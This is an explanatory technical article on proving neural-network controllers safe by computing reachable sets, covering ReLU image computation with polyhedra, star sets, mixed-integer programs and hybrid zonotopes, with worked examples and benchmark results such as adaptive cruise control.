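# Proving Neural-Network Controllers Safe by Computing Reachable Sets: Why It Works for ReLU Networks and Where It Fails

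## The control loop and what it means to prove a claim for every starting state

A neural-network controller is a trained network that reads a machine's state, such as its position and speed, and outputs a command, such as an acceleration or a turn rate. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, list self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance among the uses. They add that most people treat these networks as black boxes, which confines them to systems with the lowest safety requirements. Reachability analysis is one way to prove that a controller is safe. The analyst takes the whole set of starting states and computes every state the machine could be in after one step, two steps, and so on, instead of running the machine from each starting state separately. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, no run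 from the starting set can enter one.

For networks built from ReLU neurons (defined below) and machines whose equations are linear piece by piece, a computer can find these sets exactly. With other kinds of networks, larger networks, longer runs or more state variables, the sets can stop being exact, require too much computation, or become so much larger than the true sets that they prove nothing. In each case, the method fails to prove the same mathematical claim, which we can state using the example of a car that keeps its distance.

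### A car that keeps its distance

Control engineers call the machine being controlled, given as a mathematical model, the plant. The plant and controller together form the closed loop, in which each step's output feeds the next step's input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve such loops on which four verification tools competed. In the first, an adaptive cruise control, a lead car brakes suddenly and a network sets the acceleration of the car behind it, called the "ego" car.

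Six numbers make up the state: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. Position changes at the rate of the speed v, speed changes at the rate of the acceleration a, and the acceleration follows

da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001 v²,

where c is the commanded acceleration and the last term stands for air drag. The lead car's command stays at −2. For the ego car the network picks a new command every 0.1 s, and the car holds it until the next one. The network's five inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and the difference of their speeds. The specification, meaning the property to prove, is that for 5 s

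x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4 v_ego.

The initial set contains every starting state for which this must hold. In this example, the lead car starts between 90 and 110 m at a speed between 32 and 32.2 m/s, the ego car starts between 10 and 11 m at a speed between 30 and 30.2 m/s, and both accelerations are zero. The initial gap is therefore between 79 and 100 m, while the required gap is about 52 m. After fifty network decisions, the gap may or may not still exceed the required distance.

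Let xₜ be the state at step t. The network N gives the control input uₜ = N(xₜ), and the plant gives the next state xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). Combining the two gives a single map for the closed loop, F(x) = f(x, N(x)). A real car moves continuously, so a discrete model needs a rule for stepping. The competition uses the simplest, which adds 0.1 s times the current rate of change to the current state. *OVERT* (2021) treats a similar cruise-control problem in discrete time and requires the safe distance at steps 1 to 55. A proof for the continuous model must also cover the time between commands. For this, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, compute an extra set, a "tube" that contains every state the plant could pass through before the next command. The formulas below use discrete steps.

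The network itself is a chain of simple operations. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as z₀ = x and

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), for layers i = 1, 2, …, n.

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights Wᵢ and adds a learned vector bᵢ, which together make an affine map. It then applies an activation function σ to each coordinate separately. A controller's last layer often leaves the activation out. Three activations matter here:

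ReLU(s) = max(0, s)

sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

tanh(s) = (eˢ − e⁻ˢ) / (eˢ + e⁻ˢ)

The graph of ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves that level off at both ends, and no finite number of straight pieces reproduces them. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) gives the cruise controller five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and one output, for a total of 1,821 weights and biases. Because ReLU is made of straight pieces, the discrete-time loop would be piecewise affine if the drag term did not contain v².

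### The claim, for single runs and for sets

Let X₀ be the initial set, U the set of unsafe states and T the horizon, the number of steps over which the claim must hold. The safety claim is:

for every x₀ in X₀ and every t from 0 to T, xₜ is not in U.

Proving the claim for every x₀ in X₀ is difficult because X₀ contains infinitely many points. Handling them together requires a way to represent sets. One such representation is a polyhedron, a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, {x : Cx ≤ d}. The cruise controller's initial set is a polyhedron because each range gives two inequalities. Its unsafe set is defined by a single inequality, x_lead − x_ego < 10 + 1.4 v_ego, so it consists of all points on one side of a flat boundary in the six-dimensional state space.

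The forward image of a set S under a function is the set of all outputs the function gives on S, so F(S) = {F(x) : x in S}. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define the reachable sets by repeating this operation:

R₀ = X₀, Rₜ₊₁ = F(Rₜ).

Rₜ contains exactly the states the loop can be in at step t. The safety claim is true exactly when Rₜ ∩ U is empty for every t from 0 to T. If some Rₜ shares a point p with U, then some start in X₀ leads to p after t steps, and that start violates the claim. Conversely, if a start violates the claim at step t, the state it leads to at that step is in both U and Rₜ, so Rₜ ∩ U is not empty. We can therefore prove the claim for an infinite family of runs by checking whether two sets overlap at each of T + 1 steps.

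Many controllers also have somewhere to get to. In the competition's navigation task a robot starts at rest with both coordinates between 2.9 and 3.1. It must be in the square from −0.5 to 0.5 after 6 s, and the square from 1 to 2 that it must never enter lies on the straight line between. For such reach-avoid claims Everett and colleagues require that R_T lie inside the goal set G and that no Rₜ meet the states to be avoided at step t. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, ask for less on the reaching side:

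for every x₀ in X₀ there is some t from 0 to T with xₜ in G.

Under this formula, runs from different starting states may reach the goal at different steps. If one run is in the goal only at step 4 and another only at step 5, the formula can hold even though no single Rₜ lies inside G. A tool that only checks whether some Rₜ lies inside G will miss such cases, so the two versions need different checks.

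### Why test runs cannot prove it

A small made-up example shows what testing misses. A point moves on a line by xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, it starts anywhere between 0 and 1, and every position from 2 upwards is unsafe. The controller u = −x/2 halves the position at each step and is plainly safe. Three more ReLU neurons spoil it:

N(x) = −½ ReLU(x) + K [ReLU(x − 0.6) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.6 − w) + ReLU(x − 0.6 − 2w)].

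The bracket is zero except on the strip from 0.6 to 0.6 + 2w, where it rises to w and falls back. With w = 0.0000005 and K = 8,000,000, it adds a spike of height 4 on a strip one millionth wide. A starting state in the middle of the strip jumps to about 4.3 in one step. Every starting state outside the strip is safe, because the first step halves it to 0.5 or below and it never returns to the strip.

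If a tester draws 100,000 starts at random, the chance that all of them miss the strip is about 90%. With a million starts, it is still 37%. A weight of eight million would look odd in a trained network, but five successive layers that each multiply by 25 produce a slope of nearly ten million. More dimensions also make the search harder. The cruise controller's initial set varies in four coordinates, so a failure region that covers one percent of the range in each takes up one part in a hundred million of the set.

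The reachable set R₁, however, is the interval from 0 to about 4.3 no matter how thin the strip becomes, so finding its overlap with the unsafe set doesn't depend on luck.

Falsification, the deliberate search for runs that violate the specification, can prove a system unsafe but can never prove it safe, as Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. One counterexample is enough to prove a system unsafe, and it may turn up within seconds, so CORA, one of the four competing tools, usually begins with random simulations. When a simulation violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with set-based reachability before reporting a violation because, as Sasaki and colleagues note, simulations are not sound.

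### Sets that are larger than the truth

Liu and colleagues call a method sound if the property holds whenever the method reports that it does. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only where there is one. Given enough time, a complete method either proves the claim or finds a counterexample. Over a finite horizon, a method that computes every Rₜ exactly is both sound and complete, because each overlap test either finds no overlap or yields a state that the system can reach from some starting state.

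Xiang and Johnson consider exact reachable sets extremely difficult to compute once a network is in the loop, so they compute an over-approximation, a set Sₜ that contains Rₜ and may be larger. This is enough for a sound safety proof, because if Sₜ does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does Rₜ.

An over-approximation loses information about the true reachable set. For example, the true reachable set might be a crescent and the over-approximation a rectangle around it. If the unsafe set lies outside the rectangle, it cannot touch the crescent, so the system is safe at that step. If the unsafe set lies in the hollow of the crescent, the system is still safe, but the unsafe set overlaps the rectangle. If the unsafe set covers part of the crescent, it also overlaps the rectangle, but the system is unsafe. Anyone who has computed only the rectangle cannot distinguish the last two cases, so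 the run is inconclusive.

All four tools in the 2026 competition compute over-approximations, and all four proved the cruise-control claim, each in 3.2 s or less. In the harder quadrotor problem, the drone must climb to a set height and stay there, from starting states that vary by up to 0.4 in either direction in six of twelve state variables. The JuliaReach team's simulations suggested that the controller was correct, but the tool's sets were too loose to prove it, and the team got a proof only after shrinking the range to 0.004. CORA proved the claim for the full range in 33 s, and CROWN-Reach proved it in 3,466 s after its developers divided the initial set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach's "unknown" result therefore came from its loose bounds and was not evidence against the controller.

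Better bounds do not always make the analysis succeed. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. This means that no algorithm can answer every reachability question about such systems, however long it runs. Complete methods exist only for narrower classes, which is why the piecewise-affine case gets so much attention.

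### What the word "proved" covers

A proof over reachable sets is deterministic verification, which allows no exceptions within the model. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) contrasts it with probabilistic methods, which estimate how likely a violation is instead of ruling it out. A probabilistic guarantee allows exceptions up to a stated rate, for example that at most one start in 100,000 leads to an unsafe state. It usually comes with a stated confidence because the evidence comes from samples. The spiked controller above easily meets that guarantee if its starts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the rate no longer holds if starts in practice cluster near 0.6.

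Regulators partly decide whether an application needs a deterministic proof or a sufficiently low failure rate. Clavière and colleagues quote an aviation requirement that the probability of catastrophic failure be below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A rate can therefore be an acceptable target, although a deterministic proof does not depend on how the starting states are distributed.

A proof also holds only within the model. The cruise-control proof assumes that the lead car's braking command is −2, so it does not cover a driver who brakes harder. The result can also depend on the timing of the commands. In the competition's single-pendulum problem, a network must keep the pendulum's angle between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s to 1 s. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a network that updates its command every 0.05 s. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only networks that act continuously. With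 continuous control, Sasaki and colleagues show a run that starts from a corner of the same initial set and has not entered the required range by 0.5 s.

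## The exact image of a polyhedron under a ReLU network

The recursion Rₜ₊₁ = F(Rₜ) sends a whole set of states through the controller at every step, so an exact reachable set requires the exact image of a set under the network alone. If the network uses ReLU and the input set is a polyhedron, we can compute that image using only matrix arithmetic and linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Xiang, Tran and Johnson compute the image layer by layer in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017). Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues made the method much faster in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) by storing each polyhedron as a star set.

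### One layer, step by step

For a layer with weight matrix W, bias vector b, and a polyhedron X as its input set, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Apply the affine map, which turns X into Q = {Wx + b : x in X}. Each point z in Q lists the inputs that the layer's neurons receive just before activation.
2. For each neuron j, solve two linear programs to find the smallest value lⱼ and the largest value uⱼ that zⱼ takes on Q.
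3. If lⱼ ≥ 0, leave the set alone, because ReLU changes nothing there. If uⱼ ≤ 0, replace coordinate j by zero throughout the set.
4. If lⱼ < 0 < uⱼ, the neuron is unstable. Cut the set along zⱼ = 0, keep the part with zⱼ ≥ 0 as it is, and project the part with zⱼ ≤ 0 by replacing its coordinate j with zero.
5. Treat the next neuron in the same way on every set now in the list. After the layer's last neuron, pass the whole list to the next layer and return to step 1.

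An output layer without an activation needs only step 1.

Tran and colleagues compute the ranges once for each set that enters a layer, before making any cuts, so a later cut can produce an empty part. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and two neurons receive x and x − 0.5. Both are unstable on the full interval, but after the cut to x ≤ 0, no point satisfies x − 0.5 ≥ 0. The algorithm can detect the empty part with one more linear program and drop it.

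### Why the result is exact

If the network has k ReLU neurons, then the final list contains at most 2ᵏ polyhedra, and their union equals the image of X. The proof is by induction over the operations. The induction hypothesis is that, after each operation, the list is finite, every set in it is a polyhedron, and the union of these sets equals the set of values that inputs from X produce at that point in the network.

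At the start the list contains only X, so the claim holds.

The next step applies an affine map y = Wx + b to a union of polyhedra. The image of a union is the union of the images, so it is enough to consider one polyhedron {x : Cx ≤ d}. The pairs (x, y) with Cx ≤ d and y = Wx + b are the solutions of finitely many linear inequalities, since each equation is equivalent to two inequalities. Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes the coordinates of x one at a time and leaves finitely many linear inequalities in y alone, so the image is a polyhedron.

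Now consider a single ReLU neuron j. Let Mⱼ be the identity matrix with its j-th diagonal entry changed to zero. For any polyhedron Q,

ReLUⱼ(Q) = (Q ∩ {zⱼ ≥ 0}) ∪ Mⱼ(Q ∩ {zⱼ ≤ 0}).

Every point of Q lies in at least one of the two halves. ReLU leaves the point unchanged if zⱼ ≥ 0 and multiplies it by Mⱼ if zⱼ ≤ 0. A point with zⱼ = 0 lies in both halves, but both rules give the same result. Each half is a polyhedron because it is Q with one more inequality. The projected half is also a polyhedron because Mⱼ is linear, so the image of Q is a union of at most two polyhedra.

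A layer's activation acts on each coordinate separately, so applying ReLU₁, ReLU₂ and so on in turn gives the whole layer's activation. Repeating the argument through all layers proves the claim. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, apply the same cut-and-map step to other piecewise-linear activations.

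Because the union equals the true image, safety holds exactly when the union does not intersect the unsafe set. Xiang and colleagues can therefore call their method sound both when it reports safety and when it reports a violation.

Their version handles all the sign patterns of a layer at once instead of splitting the set one neuron at a time. For each pattern, the derivation multiplies the set by a diagonal matrix that zeroes the inactive coordinates. The final formulas and the pseudocode omit this multiplication for mixed-sign patterns, so a literal implementation would keep negative values in the output set. The theorem holds once the multiplication is restored.

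Xiang and colleagues tried the method on a network with three inputs, seven hidden layers of seven neurons each, and random weights. For a cube of inputs, they obtained 1,250 polyhedra, whose union contained all 8,000 sampled outputs. Sampling could reveal a missing piece, but only the proof can establish that the union is not too large.

### A worked example with two neurons

Let the input set be the square with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1, and let the network be

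y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The affine map gives z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Since |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, the square becomes the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable and two rounds of cutting produce four branches. The diagonals of the input square separate the inputs that belong to each branch.

| Signs | Corners of the input piece | Values after ReLU | Output y |
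|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | (0,0), (1,1), (1,−1) | triangle (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) | 2x₁ |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | (0,0), (1,1), (−1,1) | segment (0,0) to (2,0) | x₁ + x₂ |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | (0,0), (1,−1), (−1,−1) | segment (0,0) to (0,2) | x₁ − x₂ |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | (0,0), (−1,1), (−1,−1) | point (0,0) | 0 |

The two segments are edges of the triangle and the point is one of its corners, so the union is the triangle with corners (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2). The output layer adds the two coordinates. Their sum runs from 0 to 2 on the triangle, so the exact output range is [0, 2].

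Interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each number, gives a looser result. It places z₁ and z₂ in [−2, 2], each ReLU output in [0, 2], and the sum in [0, 4]. No input produces an output of 4, because that would require z₁ and z₂ to both equal 2, and z₁ reaches 2 only at the corner (1,1), where z₂ is 0. Bounding each neuron separately discards this relationship between them. If the specification were y < 3, the exact image would prove it, but the interval calculation would be inconclusive.

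### Star sets

When the computer stores a polyhedron as Cx ≤ d, the affine map is the step that takes the most computation. If W is invertible, the new inequalities are CW⁻¹(y − b) ≤ d. But in a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, W has no inverse, so the map requires elimination, which can produce very many new inequalities. Projecting the negative part of a cut set also requires elimination, because Mⱼ has no inverse.

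A star set avoids this by leaving the inequalities in their original variables. It consists of a centre c, a matrix V whose m columns are the basis vectors, and a system of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d on m coefficients α = (α₁, …, αₘ). It represents the set

{c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

Any polyhedron {x : Cx ≤ d} can be written as a star with c = 0 and V equal to the identity matrix. The coefficients α are then the network's inputs.

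An affine map sends c + Vα to

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

The result is a star with centre Wc + b, basis WV and the same inequalities, so the step takes two matrix products and a vector addition. Liu and colleagues note that a linear map takes less computation on a star than on a polyhedron in inequality form.

Adding a half-space hᵀx ≤ g is equally simple. Substituting c + Vα for x gives

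(hᵀV)α ≤ g − hᵀc,

which adds one row to C and one entry to d. The centre and basis stay as they are. Cutting at zⱼ = 0 therefore adds one inequality to each half, and the projection sets the j-th entry of c and the j-th row of V to zero.

In the worked example, the initial star has four inequalities, which keep α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. After the affine map, the basis vectors are (1,1) and (1,−1), and the inequalities are unchanged. The branch with both signs positive adds −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 and −α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0. The branch with z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 reverses the second of these and changes both basis vectors to (1,0), which flattens that quarter of the diamond into a segment.

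The remaining operations are linear programs in α. The lower bound of neuron j, for example, is

lⱼ = cⱼ + min {Vⱼα : Cα ≤ d},

where Vⱼ is the j-th row of V. A star is empty exactly when no α satisfies its inequalities. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, a paper on a Matlab verification tool, save many of these programs by first estimating each neuron's range from the ranges of the coefficients alone. If the rough estimate already excludes a change of sign, the exact range is unnecessary.

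The number of coefficients stays at m however wide the layers are. For an input star with p inequalities and a specification with s inequalities, Tran and colleagues calculate that verification amounts, in the worst case, to 2ᵏ feasibility problems, each with k + p + s inequalities in m variables. Each problem is small, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses the NNV tool, still describes the exact method as often infeasible for very large networks.

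The pieces do not depend on one another, so separate processor cores can work on them at the same time. Tran and colleagues measured the speedup on one of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Verification took 790 s on one core and 80 s on ten.

### From a bad output back to a bad input

Star sets let an analyst trace an unsafe output to the input that caused it with almost no extra computation, because the algorithm never renames or replaces the coefficients α. Suppose the input star has centre c and basis V, and one output star has centre c′, basis V′ and inequalities C′α ≤ d′. For any α that satisfies those inequalities, the input c + Vα produces the output c′ + V′α. The same inequalities therefore describe a piece of the input set on which the whole network is a single affine map.

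To test an unsafe set {y : Hy ≤ g}, the algorithm adds the inequalities

(HV′)α ≤ g − Hc′

to each output star and asks a linear-programming solver whether any α satisfies the full system. If no star has a solution, the network is safe on X. If the solver returns an α, then x = c + Vα is a concrete bad input. Running the network on x checks the result without relying on the set computation.

In the example, suppose outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. On the right-hand quarter of the square, the output is 2α₁, so the extra inequality is 2α₁ ≥ 1.5. One solution is α = (1, 0), where the network outputs ReLU(1) + ReLU(1) = 2.

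The inequalities also describe the full set of bad inputs. In the right-hand quarter, these form the strip with x₁ ≥ 0.75. In the upper quarter, they form a small triangle with corners (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1), and in the lower quarter, its mirror image. The left-hand quarter has none. The two segments in the table lie inside the triangle of outputs, so dropping them would not change the verdict, but it would lose bad inputs such as (0.6, 1), where the output is 1.6. An implementation may therefore want to keep pieces that look redundant.

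Tran and colleagues prove that the same construction gives every bad input for any ReLU network. For one ACAS Xu network and a property it violates, the output set consisted of 421 stars, of which 60 reached the unsafe region. Given the output set, the program assembled the complete set of bad inputs in about one second. At the time, Tran and colleagues knew of no other method that could do this.

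They also remark that random simulation can find a single counterexample efficiently. That depends on how much of the input set is bad. For the spiked controller described earlier, the bad starts fill less than a millionth of the starting interval, but the exact method finds them directly. The three added neurons change sign at 0.6, 0.6 + w and 0.6 + 2w, which cuts the starting interval into four pieces. On the rising side of the spike, the next position is

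x/2 + K(x − 0.6).

With K = 8,000,000, this reaches 2 when x is about 0.6000002. The corresponding formula for the falling side drops below 2 at about 0.6000008. Every starting point between these two values is unsafe at the first step, and a linear program finds one.

### Polyhedra by inequalities, vertices or faces

An ordinary polyhedron stored as a list of inequalities is also easy to cut, since the cut only adds one more inequality. Storing a bounded polyhedron as a list of vertices, or corner points, makes affine maps easy instead, because the map only has to be applied to each vertex. Cutting it is then harder, because it requires finding the new vertices where the cutting plane crosses the edges.

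The vertex list can also be enormous. A box in m dimensions is described by 2m inequalities but has 2ᵐ vertices. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so its input box needs 10 inequalities or 32 vertices. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so its box needs 1,568 inequalities or about 10²³⁶ vertices.

A program could switch between the two forms to do each operation in the more suitable one, but the conversion also takes a lot of computation. The *NNV* paper names affine maps and these conversions as the main obstacles for the polyhedron method. In the 2019 comparison on ACAS Xu networks, where both methods had 90 cores, star sets were on average more than 70 times faster than polyhedra. The real factor is unknown because many polyhedron runs reached the one-hour limit.

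Another exact representation can be faster than star sets. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) uses a face lattice, which records a polyhedron's vertices, edges and higher-dimensional faces, and which faces contain which. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), this method outperformed exact star sets on the ACAS Xu benchmarks. Those networks have five inputs, which favours the method because the number of faces grows quickly with dimension. A five-dimensional box has 243 faces, counting the box itself, and each further dimension triples the count.

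### One binary variable per unstable neuron

A mixed-integer linear program can describe all the pieces at once, without listing them. It is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, let a be its output and let δ be a variable that is either 0 or 1. The conditions are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The constraints force a = z with z ≥ 0 when δ = 1, and a = 0 with z ≤ 0 when δ = 0, which are the two branches of ReLU. A stable neuron needs only a linear equation, so the number of binary variables equals the number of unstable neurons.

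The full program also contains the inequalities of the input set, the affine maps of all layers and the inequalities of the unsafe set. Its solutions are exactly the bad inputs together with the neuron values they produce, so any solution the solver finds contains a counterexample.

For the two-neuron example, the program has two binary variables, and maximizing y gives 2. A solver typically begins by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem has a maximum of 3, attained at x = (1, 0), where both neurons output 1.5. The solver then fixes individual variables at 0 or 1 until the upper bound falls from 3 to 2. If only outputs of 3.5 or more were unsafe, the relaxed problem would prove safety without the solver examining any sign patterns, but on a hard problem the solver may have to examine very many.

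A mixed-integer program is therefore a good choice for a single yes-or-no question, but it does not give the shape of the output set, and each new specification requires another search. Tran and colleagues found that computing the output set with star sets took about 95% of the verification time, so testing a second specification on the same inputs takes little extra time.

Mixed-integer analysis can give an exact answer for a network with several outputs, because an unsafe set such as a₁ + a₂ ≥ 3 can enter the program directly as an inequality on both outputs. The face-lattice paper raises a different objection, that the analysis loses exactness with several outputs, which is right when the analysis finds the range of each output separately and returns a box. In the example, that box would be a square that includes the impossible point (2, 2).

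### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope combines the binary variables of a mixed-integer program with a set that further operations can transform. It has the form

{c + Gξ + Bβ : Aξ + Dβ = e},

where every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1 and every entry of β is either −1 or 1. The columns of G and B are its continuous and binary generators. Without β and the equations, the set is a zonotope, a centrally symmetric polyhedron. With the equations but still without β, it is a constrained zonotope, which can be any bounded polyhedron. Each choice of β gives one constrained zonotope, possibly empty, so q binary entries can represent a union of 2^q of them in a single expression.

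Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, follow the star algorithm up to the cut, then join the two halves into one hybrid zonotope instead of keeping two sets. Their union formula copies the binary entries of both halves and adds one more, so q entries become 2q + 1. A set that starts with no binary entries would have 2⁴⁰ − 1 of them after 40 unstable neurons.

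The construction in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) needs only 40. It builds the graph of ReLU, the set of points (z, ReLU(z)) for z between −a and a, with a large enough that this range covers every input the neuron can receive. The graph consists of two line segments that are edges of one parallelogram. Two shifted copies of the parallelogram each touch it along one of those edges, so intersecting the original with the union of the copies leaves exactly the two segments. The resulting representation uses one binary generator, four continuous generators and two equations.

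Joining the neurons through the network's affine maps gives a hybrid zonotope with one binary generator per neuron. It contains the pairs (x, y) where y is the network's output for x. To find the outputs for a particular input set, one intersects the pairs with that set and keeps only the y values. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the same kind of construction during training.

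The set of pairs can be reused when the input set changes. Ortiz and colleagues used this to test a network with ten ReLU neurons that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens with 99.5% accuracy on its test images. They gradually widened a box around the average image of each digit and computed the exact output range at each width. Once the box allowed deviations of about 0.3 standard deviations per pixel, it contained some images that the network misclassified.

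The compact form still contains the individual pieces. In another of their examples, a network with 40 neurons approximates cos(x₁) + sin(x₂). Of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values of β, 829 satisfy the equations, and each of these matches one on-off pattern of the neurons. The star algorithm would produce a separate set for each pattern, and each set would need only a linear program. A hybrid zonotope avoids building these sets separately, but testing whether it is empty, finding its bounds and checking whether it lies inside another set all require mixed-integer programs. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verification tool that uses hybrid zonotopes, says that they transfer the complexity to the solver.

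Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes*, further reduce the number of binary variables for networks that carry an internal state from one step to the next. They first bound every neuron's input and give binary generators only to the unstable neurons. The user can also limit the number of binary variables. If there are more unstable neurons than the limit allows, the method replaces the ReLU graph of some of them with the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and it uses the areas of these triangles to choose which neurons to relax. The set is exact if the limit is high enough that no neuron is relaxed, and an over-approximation otherwise.

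## From one network evaluation to a proof about the whole run

The exact image of Rₜ under the network is the set of all commands the controller can give at step t. To find Rₜ₊₁, we also need to know which command the controller gives in each state, because the plant's next state depends on both. If we keep each state paired with its command, one step of the loop has the same structure as a ReLU network, and we can repeat the cut-and-map procedure for every step in the horizon.

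### One step of the loop

Suppose the plant is piecewise affine. Finitely many polyhedral regions Pᵢ then cover the pairs (x, u), and on each region

f(x, u) = Aᵢx + Bᵢu + cᵢ.

The ReLU controller is piecewise affine too. Its on-off patterns divide the state space into polyhedra Qⱼ, and on each of them N(x) = Kⱼx + kⱼ. Substituting this command into the plant gives

F(x) = (Aᵢ + BᵢKⱼ)x + Bᵢkⱼ + cᵢ

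for every x in Qⱼ whose pair (x, Kⱼx + kⱼ) lies in Pᵢ. These x form a polyhedron, because replacing u by an affine function of x turns the linear inequalities of Pᵢ into linear inequalities in x alone. With p plant regions and q controller regions there are at most pq pieces, so the closed loop F is piecewise affine.

To find the image of a finite union of polyhedra under F, we cut each polyhedron along the boundaries of these pieces and apply the matching affine map to each part. The result is another finite union of polyhedra. By induction, every reachable set from R₁ to R_T is a finite union of polyhedra, and we can use linear programs to test each polyhedron for overlap with the unsafe set. The sets remain exact, but the number of polyhedra can grow at every step, which may make a long run require too much computation.

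Star sets make the pairing of state and command automatic. On one branch of the network, the state is x = c + Vα and the command is u = c′ + V′α, with the same coefficients α and the same inequalities. The next state is

(Aᵢc + Bᵢc′ + cᵢ) + (AᵢV + BᵢV′)α.

As with a single network, the coefficients describe the starting state, so an α that puts the state in the unsafe set at step 40 also identifies the state where the failing run began.

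*Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) covers plants of the form x(k+1) = A_σ(k) x(k) + B_σ(k) u(k), where a switching signal σ selects one of several linear models at each step. The initial set may already be a union of bounded polyhedra. If the analyst knows the switching signal in advance, each step involves only one linear model; otherwise, the reachable set has to include the images under all the models.

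If the loop is piecewise affine, the analyst can also work backwards from the unsafe set. On a piece where F(x) = Ax + b, the states that enter {y : Hy ≤ g} in one step are those with HAx ≤ g − Hb, so the backward set is again a finite union of polyhedra. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2025) shows how to compute this set exactly for known linear plants. The loop is safe for T steps if no starting state lies in the unsafe set or in any of the T backward sets.

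Disturbances complicate the backward computation because they can give one state many successors. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the states that may enter a set from those that must enter it. A safety proof has to rule out every starting state that may reach the unsafe set, while a proof of reaching the goal needs starting states that must reach it.

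### A loop small enough to compute by hand

Consider a plant with one state variable,

x′ = 1.2x + u,

where x′ is the next state. Without control, every positive state grows by 20% per step. The controller has a single ReLU neuron, u = −1.2 ReLU(x − 0.5), and the initial set is [0, 1]. The closed loop has two pieces:

F(x) = 1.2x if x ≤ 0.5

F(x) = 1.2x − 1.2(x − 0.5) = 0.6 if x ≥ 0.5.

The lower half of the initial set maps to [0, 0.6] and the upper half maps to the single point 0.6, so R₁ = [0, 0.6]. Applying F again sends [0, 0.5] to [0, 0.6] and [0.5, 0.6] to 0.6, so R₂ = R₁.

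A set S is invariant if F(S) lies inside S. A run that enters such a set never leaves it, and here every run is in [0, 0.6] after one step. Two image computations therefore prove that x ≤ 0.6 at step 1 and at every later step. The bound does not apply at step 0, when x can be as large as 1.

Now suppose the analyst computes one range for the state and another for the command, then adds them. For x in [0, 1], the plant's term 1.2x lies in [0, 1.2] and the command lies in [−0.6, 0], so their sum lies in [−0.6, 1.2]. Starting the next step from this interval gives [−1.56, 1.44], and after five steps the interval is about [−7.98, 2.49]. It keeps growing, although the true set stays within [0, 0.6].

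The upper end of 1.2 comes from combining x = 1 with u = 0, but the controller gives −0.6 at x = 1. The lower end of −0.6 comes from combining x = 0 with the command for x = 1. If states of 1.1 or more are unsafe, these impossible pairs make the analysis inconclusive after one step.

In this calculation, the network's image is exact and both ranges are correct. The error appears only when the analyst adds the ranges as if any command could occur with any state.

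Conversely, a loose description of the controller can be good enough if it keeps the link. Replace the graph of the ReLU neuron over [0, 1] by the triangle that encloses it. The command then satisfies

−0.6x ≤ u ≤ min(0, 0.6 − 1.2x),

and adding 1.2x gives

0.6x ≤ x′ ≤ min(1.2x, 0.6).

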